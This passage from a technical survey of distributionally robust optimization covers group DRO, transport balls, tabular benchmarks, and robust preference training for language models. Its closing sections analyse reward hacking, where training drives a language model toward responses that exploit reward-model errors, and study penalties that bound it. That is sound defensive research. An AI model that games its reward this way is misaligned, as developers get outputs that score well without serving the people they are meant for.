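where $P$ is the clean distribution and $\widetilde P$ can be anything. If the losses on $P$ have a bounded fourth moment, the worst-case loss of the resulting model on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times $\epsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR and $\epsilon^{1/4}$ for a chi-squared ball. For losses with lighter tails, the exponents approach 1 and 1/2. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these exponents. At $\epsilon=1\%$, the last two correspond to 0.01 and 0.1 before constants, so a chi-squared ball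 is far more sensitive to bad data. The reason is that it can raise the probability of rare events much further than CVaR can.

They compared the methods on COMPAS, on hair colour in the CelebA photographs and on CivilComments, a set of 269,038 training comments in which the model has to recognise toxic ones. CelebA and CivilComments each had 16 overlapping groups. These are the accuracies on the worst group:

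| Dataset | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO had a higher worst-group accuracy than the corresponding robust method in every case, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. On CelebA, the chi-squared ball reduced average accuracy from 95.0% to 83.9%, a much larger drop than in the digit experiment, and DORO reduced it further to 82.2%. But the filter made training steadier, reducing the standard deviation of average accuracy between passes from 8.9 points to 1.6.

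The method trains without group labels, but Zhai and colleagues needed them in their experiments to choose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. They tried choosing without group labels and found no satisfactory rule. They note that two selection rules proposed by Michel and colleagues performed much worse than selection with labels.

The filter depends on mislabelled examples having higher losses than hard but correctly labelled ones. The smallest group in CelebA has about 0.8% of the images, and the best $\epsilon$ was 0.5%. If that group had the highest losses, the filter would discard more than half of it. Without the filter, the best-performing radius for the chi-squared ball was about 2.7. That ball contains every subpopulation with a share of at least 15.5%, so its guarantee does not cover the smallest groups in full.

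### Shifts in the inputs only

A divergence ball over complete examples includes distributions in which the labels shift as well as the inputs. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that this makes their approach more conservative than most domain adaptation methods, which assume that only the inputs shift. Such an input-only shift might occur if a hospital starts to see older patients while the risk for a patient of a given age stays the same.

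Under this assumption, the density ratio depends only on the input $x$. Write $m(x)$ for the expected loss at input $x$, averaged over the possible labels. The worst-case loss over the chi-squared ball then has the same formula as before, with $m$ in place of the loss:

$$\inf_\eta\left\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(m(X)-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\right\}.$$

The variance of the loss is the variance of $m(X)$ plus the average variance of the loss at a fixed input. Only the first part adds to the penalty under the narrower set, so errors that occur at random regardless of the input no longer raise the worst case, as in the audits of Li and colleagues. But if the inputs determine exactly where the model fails, the two sets give the same result.

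The difficulty is that $m(x)$ is unknown. Most inputs occur only once in a dataset, and one loss says little about the average over possible labels. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) addresses this by requiring the weights to change smoothly with the input. For a chi-squared ball, the square-root term in the formula, without its factor $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$, is the highest value of

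$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(X)(\ell-\eta)\big]$$

over non-negative functions $h$ whose square averages at most 1. On a sample, an unrestricted $h$ could single out each high loss and would give the full ball again. A smooth $h$ has to give neighbouring inputs similar weights, so random variation in their labels tends to average out.

The modeller has to choose how fast the weights may change. If the real boundary between easy and hard inputs is sharper than this choice allows, the estimate is too low. With many input variables, most examples have few close neighbours, which makes averaging less effective. The guarantee no longer holds if the relation between inputs and labels changes, as often happens in tabular data.

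### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

Transport-distance balls can cover inputs that are impossible under $P$, because they allow each example to move. The modeller chooses a cost $c(z,\tilde z)$ for turning example $z$ into $\tilde z$, and the ball contains every distribution that one can reach from $P$ at an average cost of at most $r$. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, use this dual formula for the worst-case loss:

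$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{\tilde z}\big\{\ell(\tilde z)-\lambda c(z,\tilde z)\big\}\Big]\right\}.$$

For each training example, the inner step searches for an altered version with a high loss and a low cost. If moves up to a distance $\delta$ have zero cost and longer ones are not allowed, the search finds the version with the highest loss within $\delta$ of each example. Training on these versions is adversarial training, a standard defence against deliberately altered inputs.

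The effect on the model differs from that of a chi-squared ball. Take a loss that rises in a straight line with the input, with slope $a$, and let the cost be the squared distance. The search gains $a^2/(4\lambda)$ on every example, and the best $\lambda$ gives a worst-case loss of

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+|a|\sqrt r.$$

The penalty depends on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the input, whereas a chi-squared ball penalises differences in loss between examples. A network that has memorised its training data has no such differences left to penalise, but its loss can still be sensitive to small changes in the input.

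Transport balls are also better suited to small changes in many features. The earlier shift of half a standard deviation in each of 100 independent features lies outside every useful chi-squared ball. Its average squared distance is 25, because squared distances add across features instead of multiplying.

Changes in the mix of groups are harder to cover with sets that only move examples. Raising a group from 10% to 50% of the data would require moving 40% of all examples far enough to become members of the group. In most of Birrell and Shen's analysis, changing a label has infinite cost, so class shares cannot change. Birrell and Shen therefore also study a combined set, which first reweights the examples at a cost given by an f-divergence and then moves them. They cite earlier experiments in which this combination improved adversarial training.

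Birrell and Shen prove that the lowest worst-case loss on a sample is close to the lowest worst-case loss on $P$. For losses between 0 and 1, the difference in either direction exceeds $2D_n+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, $\varepsilon$ is 0.012. $D_n$ measures the complexity of the model class and can be much larger than $\varepsilon$ for a big network. The result requires bounded losses that change at a limited rate with the input, and their version for combined sets covers only classification. The result suits a fixed radius, unlike much earlier work on transport balls.

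The protection depends on how well the chosen distance reflects the changes that matter. In an image of a printed number, dimming every pixel slightly can move the image farther than erasing the decimal point, although only erasing the point changes the meaning. Duchi and Namkoong point out that transport balls have workable formulas only in restrictive cases and require heavy computation.

### When one group is harder than the others

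If the modeller can label the relevant groups, group DRO excludes most of the implausible shifts by considering only changes in the groups' shares. It can still be too conservative. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) describes a group whose examples come from bad cameras. That group's loss remains the highest however the model is trained, so group DRO trains only for that group and allows large losses on the others in return for small gains on it.

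Suppose a model predicts a single number $\theta$ for two groups and is trained with squared error. Group A's targets have mean 0 and variance 1, and group B's have mean 1 and variance 4. The expected losses are $\theta^2+1$ for A and $(\theta-1)^2+4$ for B. Group B's loss is higher for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so group DRO gives $\theta=1$, with a loss of 2 for A and 4 for B.

Słowik and Bottou suggest subtracting a calibration constant from each group's loss, such as the lowest loss the same kind of model can reach when trained for that group alone. Here the constants are 1 and 4, which leaves losses of $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$. The larger of these is minimised at $\theta=0.5$. Group A's loss falls from 2 to 1.25, while group B's rises from 4 to 4.25. Whether that is fair depends on the application, and they argue that explicit constants at least keep this decision separate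 from the mathematics.

They also draw a practical rule from these constants. No robust method can do better on a group than a model trained for that group alone, so if even that model performs unacceptably, the modeller should look for better data or a better model before using DRO. This check isn't possible with a divergence ball, which has no named groups and so no separate standard for each.

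### Is robust training just rebalancing?

Słowik and Bottou mainly object that group DRO may be unnecessary. At any local minimum of the highest group loss, some set of group weights makes the weighted gradients sum to zero. The robust solution is therefore also a stationary point of ordinary training on a dataset reweighted that way. They prove this for non-convex losses too, and extend it to infinite sets of distributions under further conditions. In the example above, equal weights on the two groups give $\theta=0.5$, and putting all the weight on group B gives $\theta=1$.

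For non-convex losses, the stationary point could be a local maximum of the reweighted loss. Słowik and Bottou argue that the usual algorithms for group DRO cannot find such points, so in practice running them differs little from training on well-chosen weights.

As with convex losses, the reply is that finding those weights requires solving the robust problem first. Balancing the groups can also greatly reduce overall accuracy. In their own illustration, a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way was right on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. Group DRO changed this to 83% and 82%. If the minority made up 10% of the data, overall accuracy would fall from 93.1% to 82.9%.

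The practical value of these weights depends on how much they improve on a simple guess, such as equal weight for every group. Sagawa and colleagues found that sampling every group equally gave most of the benefit of group DRO on two image tasks but none on a language task. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adds a comparison on tables of personal and commercial data.

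They used five datasets, with tasks such as predicting income or credit-card default, and treated each combination of a yes-or-no attribute and the label as a group. Some of the methods build on TabPFN and TabICL, pretrained networks that predict the label of a new row from a set of labelled rows, called the context. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five datasets. The first accuracy column weights all groups equally, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost on the original mix of people.

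| Method | Needs group labels | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| Chi-squared ball | No | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| CVaR | No | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| KL ball | No | 69.0% | 43.2% |
| Group DRO, network | Yes | 76.5% | 71.8% |
| TabICL, ordinary context | No | 73.6% | 47.5% |
| TabICL, balanced context | Yes | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| TabPFN, group DRO on estimated groups | No | 79.3% | 72.6% |

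Balancing the groups in TabICL's context raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points without further training, while group DRO raised it by 27 points over the ordinary network. The two methods start from different models, but the comparison gives little reason to prefer group DRO when group labels are available. On a separate income task within three US states, group DRO did slightly better, scoring 78.0% against 76.1%.

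The divergence balls did much worse. Kim and colleagues took those three results from a 2025 paper by Tong and colleagues, so differences in the experiments may account for part of the gap. They also ran a test that avoids this problem, adapting the same small part of TabPFN with a chi-squared ball at several radii. No positive radius gave a higher average worst-group accuracy than the ordinary average loss, whereas group DRO on estimated groups raised the figure from 47.3% to 72.6%.

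One likely reason is noise. The columns of such tables do not fully determine a person's income or whether they will default, so many high losses come from unpredictable cases scattered across all groups. A chi-squared ball gives these cases more weight. The successful method instead uses TabPFN's internal representation to sort the rows of each class into clusters, and treats each cluster as a group. Random errors largely average out within a cluster.

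This adds the assumption that the clusters resemble the groups that matter. Worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with two clusters per class but 61.4% with eight. When Kim and colleagues trained on income data from Massachusetts and tested in Michigan, the adapted model reached 66.4% on the worst group, less than the unadapted TabPFN's 71.9%. It reached 76.4% with the true groups, so they suspect that the estimated groups did not match the true ones.

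### Natural shifts in tabular data

The income data also allow a test on a natural shift, from one state to another. Within the three states, training with the chi-squared ball gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.0%, slightly above the 63.7% of ordinary training. When the test data came from a different state, its worst-group accuracy averaged 60.9%, below the 62.6% of ordinary training. Its accuracy averaged over groups was also lower, at 73.4% against 77.2%. It did slightly better than ordinary training on the transfer from Arizona to Massachusetts and worse on the other two.

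*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion, finding DRO with chi-squared, KL and Wasserstein balls ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that nobody had previously evaluated many of the proposed robust methods rigorously on tabular data.

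The kind of shift may be part of the explanation. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 86,000 model configurations to examine natural shifts in five tabular datasets. The most common shifts were changes in the relation between inputs and labels. For instance, people with the same job and education may earn different amounts in different states. They point out that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on shifts in the inputs, and that conclusions from those benchmarks can fail when the relation between inputs and labels changes.

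A divergence ball contains such changes, but that alone does not improve the model. Suppose the more common label has a probability of 70% for every input, and this falls to 60%. The chi-squared divergence is only 0.024. The error of a classifier that predicts the common label rises from 30% to 40%, which is exactly the worst case for that radius. Robust training cannot lower this worst-case error, because the common label is still the best prediction. If the probability fell to 40% for some inputs, the best prediction for those inputs would change. The modeller cannot tell from the training data which inputs those will be, and would need labelled examples from the new setting or outside knowledge of what has changed.

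## Divergence balls in language-model training

The training distribution $P$ differs between the stages of language-model training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and $P$ is a mixture of sources such as web pages, books and scientific papers. In later training, $P$ is usually a distribution of prompts, or of comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two responses. Some methods instead measure divergence from a reference model, typically the model before this later training, so $P$ is the distribution of the reference model's responses.

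A guarantee over a ball around the text mixture would bound the average log loss on any mix of text in the ball. For a ball around the preference comparisons, it would bound the average loss in predicting preferences if the prompts or people's tastes changed within the ball. For a ball around a reference model, the useful bound is on the error of the reward that developers use to score responses. These bounds limit how often a model gives false or harmful answers only if the loss measures exactly that.

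### Mixtures of text sources

Language models rarely fit all their pretraining text perfectly, so the weights on examples still affect the trained model. But robust training on the log loss has a different problem, because a flexible enough model learns the highest-entropy distribution in the set. Suppose a language had only four sentences, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 19% and 1%, and the last was garbled. Ordinary training reproduces these probabilities. Training on CVaR at $\alpha=4\%$ gives every sentence 25%, because the set allows any sentence to become up to 25 times as common and so includes the uniform distribution.

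*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) describes how CVaR over single sentences can improve the modelling of invalid sentences at the expense of valid ones. It instead proposes topic CVaR, which groups text by topic. A garbled sentence then gains weight only along with the rest of its topic.

*DoReMi* (2023) uses group DRO to choose the pretraining data. It trains a small proxy model on sources labelled in advance, then uses the resulting source weights to sample the data for a larger model. The larger model trains in the ordinary way, so no worst-case guarantee carries over to it.

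The weights can also depend heavily on the size of the proxy. These are three of the sources in the Pile, a public collection of training text, with the weights from proxies of 280 million and 1 billion parameters:

| Source | Original mix | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 10.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Books3 (books) | 6.8% | 2.2% | 7.4% |

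The paper describes the patterns as similar except for which set of web pages gets the most weight, but a developer could not read either column as the worst-case mix for the larger model.

The data mix that DoReMi starts from also seems to matter. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) reports results for three versions of DoReMi, labelled OLMo, Proportional and Uniform, apparently after their starting mixes. The first two had similar losses. Uniform had a higher loss on all five tests at every compute budget, and its largest run did worse than OLMo's smallest, which used a fiftieth of the compute. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Uniform's largest run had a loss of 2.42, compared with 1.97 for OLMo's smallest.

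Other methods choose the mix by its measured results. RegMix trains models on a sample of mixes and fits a regression to predict performance from the source weights. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) compares its method with RegMix and DoReMi, and in one test it optimises the mix for three named tasks. This gives no protection against an unknown shift, but it makes sense for developers who know which tasks matter to them.

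### A ball around the preference data

The usual method of preference training first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines the two steps. Write $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the model gives response $a$ to prompt $s$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. If people preferred $a_w$ to $a_l$, the loss is

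$$-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta),\qquad h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid s)},$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

The people who use a model may have different preferences from those who labelled its data. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) therefore minimise the worst-case DPO loss over a ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. They propose two methods, KLDPO, which uses a KL ball, and WDPO, which uses a Wasserstein ball.

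They prove that the parameters learned from $n$ comparisons approach the best robust parameters at the rate $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the error thus takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could improve the rate. The theorem covers log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\psi(s,a)}$ for known features $\psi$. It also requires every distribution in the ball to vary in all directions of the feature space.

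The constants in the Wasserstein bound are large. With ten features, $\beta=0.1$, parameters of length at most 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is uninformative below about 6.7 million comparisons, even with the best possible coverage. The proof sketch also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a policy fixed in advance, and does not explain how the bound extends to a policy chosen from the data. Xu and colleagues state that the analysis extends to smooth neural networks, but it relies on strong convexity, which such networks generally lack.

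The algorithms used on language models are approximations. KLDPO gives comparison $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. This is the right form for a KL ball, but the developer fixes $\tau$ instead of the radius, so the radius changes as the losses change. In several runs $\tau$ was 0.005, so a comparison with a loss 0.01 higher than another's got 7.4 times the weight. Because KLDPO only reweights existing comparisons, it could not prepare the model for users who prefer blunt responses if every labeller preferred polite ones.

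WDPO adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho_0\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}.$$

The result that justifies this formula assumes a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the formula is only a heuristic for protecting against a change in preferences.

Xu and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 and three Llama models. They trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then judged it by preferences that increasingly favoured anger. Ordinary DPO did best when these preferences matched the training data, but the robust methods did better as the preferences moved away from it. With the smallest Llama model, both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures of response quality, including three not used in training.

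They also trained the Llama models on preferences from a single reward model and scored them on general benchmarks. These are the results for the two larger models on four of the six:

| Model and method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
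| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's gains in instruction following and mathematics are large, but the comparison does not include the models before preference training. KLDPO may therefore have improved their mathematics or only damaged it less than DPO did. The benchmarks also do not measure the DPO loss, so these gains are experimental findings that the theorem does not cover.

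### Shifts in labels, prompts or difficulty

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) exclude implausible prompts and responses by allowing only the labels to change. They argue that developers control the prompts and responses, but collecting more data does not remove the noise in people's judgements.

Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. It then applies a chi-squared ball, defined without the factor of one half, to each comparison separately. If the model favours the first response, the worst-case probability is

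$$\hat p=\max\left\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\right\}.$$

At $q=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, for example, $\hat p$ is 0.555. This solution is exact and takes almost no compute. Unless $\hat p$ reaches 0, using it is equivalent to adding $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\,\beta|h_\theta|$ to the DPO loss, a term that penalises confidence most when people are evenly split. If a comparison has only one label, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the penalty disappears, so the developer needs several votes per comparison, a probability from a reward model, or artificially smoothed labels.

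Kim, Verma and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a set of 60,000 comparisons, after flipping some of the preferences. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred response. DrDPO is an earlier method based on a KL ball.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
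| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper claims that DPO-PRO was better at every noise level on this measure, but at 30% it did worse than both other methods. The type of noise may explain this. Flipping 30% of labels turns a true preference of 90% into 66%, and robust training then guards against the preference being even weaker, when it is actually stronger. Flipping 60% turns 90% into 42%, so the data favour the wrong response and a method that learns less from them has an advantage.

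In a second task, a language model wrote reward functions for scheduling calls in a maternal health programme. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, against 45.0% for DPO, but without noise it won only 35.3%, against 55.0% for DPO. It is hard to see why noise would nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so this result needs replication.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball to allow for changes in the prompts. *TPO* (2026) combines uncertainty sets at three levels: the mix of groups, the prompts within each group and the preferences on a given prompt. This describes possible shifts in more detail, but the developer has to decide how much change to allow at each level.

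Group DRO can also be used in reinforcement learning of reasoning models, which often rewards a model just for a correct answer. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts, for example by how difficult they currently are for the model. These groups are separate from those in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples several answers to one prompt and scores each relative to the others.

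Group DRO can give more weight to hard prompts, but if every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, all the answers have the same reward and GRPO gets no learning signal, so the extra weight doesn't help. The hardest group also has the highest loss by construction, so Słowik and Bottou's objection that group DRO may focus on small gains in one group applies here too. If the groups change as the model improves, a low loss on the worst group doesn't guarantee a low loss on any fixed set of prompts.

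### When training itself causes the shift

A reward model learns from responses that the reference model wrote. Training then moves the language model towards responses with high scores, including some that score well only because of errors in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. The developer does not know where the errors are, but can control how far the trained model moves from the reference model.

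Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the covariance argument behind the chi-squared bound to limit the harm. Suppose the reward that training uses (the proxy) and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ on the reference model's responses. Measure each reward as its difference from the reference model's average, in standard deviations, and write $\widetilde Z$ for the proxy and $Z$ for the true reward. On the reference model's responses, the error $\widetilde Z-rZ$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. If the trained model's responses have a chi-squared divergence of $D$ from the reference model's, the mean error can rise to at most $\sqrt{2D(1-r^2)}$. Therefore

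$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{2D(1-r^2)}\right).$$

Suppose training raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.5. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.13 standard deviations.

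With a ball around the training data, the modeller can compute the loss but does not know the later distribution. Here, the true reward is unknown, but the developer can compute how likely each response is under both models and penalise the divergence. The guarantee for a given model therefore doesn't depend on guessing a radius, but it does depend on $r$, which the developer can only estimate from more reliable judgements. It applies only to the prompts and reference model used to measure $r$ and $D$, so it does not cover a later change in users.

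The bound may also not be positive for any policy, even when some policy improves both rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1. Maximising the bound still rules out a result worse than the reference model, because staying at the reference gives a bound of zero.

### Why chi-squared instead of KL?

Developers already penalise the KL divergence from the reference model, but this divergence grows much more slowly than the chi-squared divergence as rare responses become common. If a model concentrates on a tenth of the reference model's responses, keeping their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is 2.3 and the chi-squared divergence is 4.5. If it concentrates on a thousandth of them, the two values rise to 6.9 and 499.5.

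*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the chi-squared divergence $D$ determines how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to the new model's responses. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the average error on those responses is at most $\sqrt{1+2D}$ times the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. That factor is 3.2 in the first case above and 31.6 in the second, so the error bound grows tenfold while the KL divergence only triples.

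Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO), changes one line of DPO. In a penalised objective with divergence function $f$, the best model's density ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ satisfies

$$\text{reward}=\beta f'(z)+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

For KL, $f'(z)$ is $\log z$ up to a constant, which leads to the DPO loss. For chi-squared alone, it is $z$, but the formula fails when the best model gives a response zero probability. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together, which replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$. They also clip large differences between the two responses.

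An example from the $\chi$PO paper shows what the extra term does. The reference model gives response A a probability of one half, B and C a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, and D the rest. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C and D. With $n=1{,}000$ comparisons, about 14% of datasets contain neither B nor C, and the learned reward may then swap their rewards. If it does, at $\beta=0.05$ DPO would give C a probability of 96%, whereas $\chi$PO would give it 0.5% and choose A almost always. A larger $\beta$ helps DPO, but at 0.2 it still gives 7.5% to D, which also has a true reward of 0.

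Theorem 3.1 compares the trained model with any other policy $\pi^*$. With a suitable $\beta$, the trained model's expected reward falls short by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\big(1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the highest possible reward, $V$ bounds the differences in reward that the policies imply, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound requires only that the reference model's responses cover the comparison policy $\pi^*$ well. The corresponding bounds for DPO and similar methods depend on how well the responses cover every candidate policy.

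The theorem assumes exact optimisation, that the candidates include the best policy for the penalised objective, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. For a large network, the constants make the bound too loose to be useful numerically. At $R=5$, $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000. The theorem is therefore more useful for justifying the choice of penalty than for certifying a particular model.

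Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the penalty on a language model, using a large reward model to stand in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, which was 0.27. Both penalised results also use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer normally cannot observe.

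For a chatbot that gives a single reply, a penalty on the distribution of responses is enough. In longer tasks, small changes in each action can lead to very different situations, so the theorem uses the divergence between the two policies' distributions over situations and actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a chi-squared penalty on actions alone left the true reward at $-74.8$ thousand, slightly below the reference policy's $-72.6$ thousand. Penalising the divergence over situations and actions raised it to $-47.6$ thousand. No exact formula for this divergence is available in such environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it. The theorem does not cover that network's errors.
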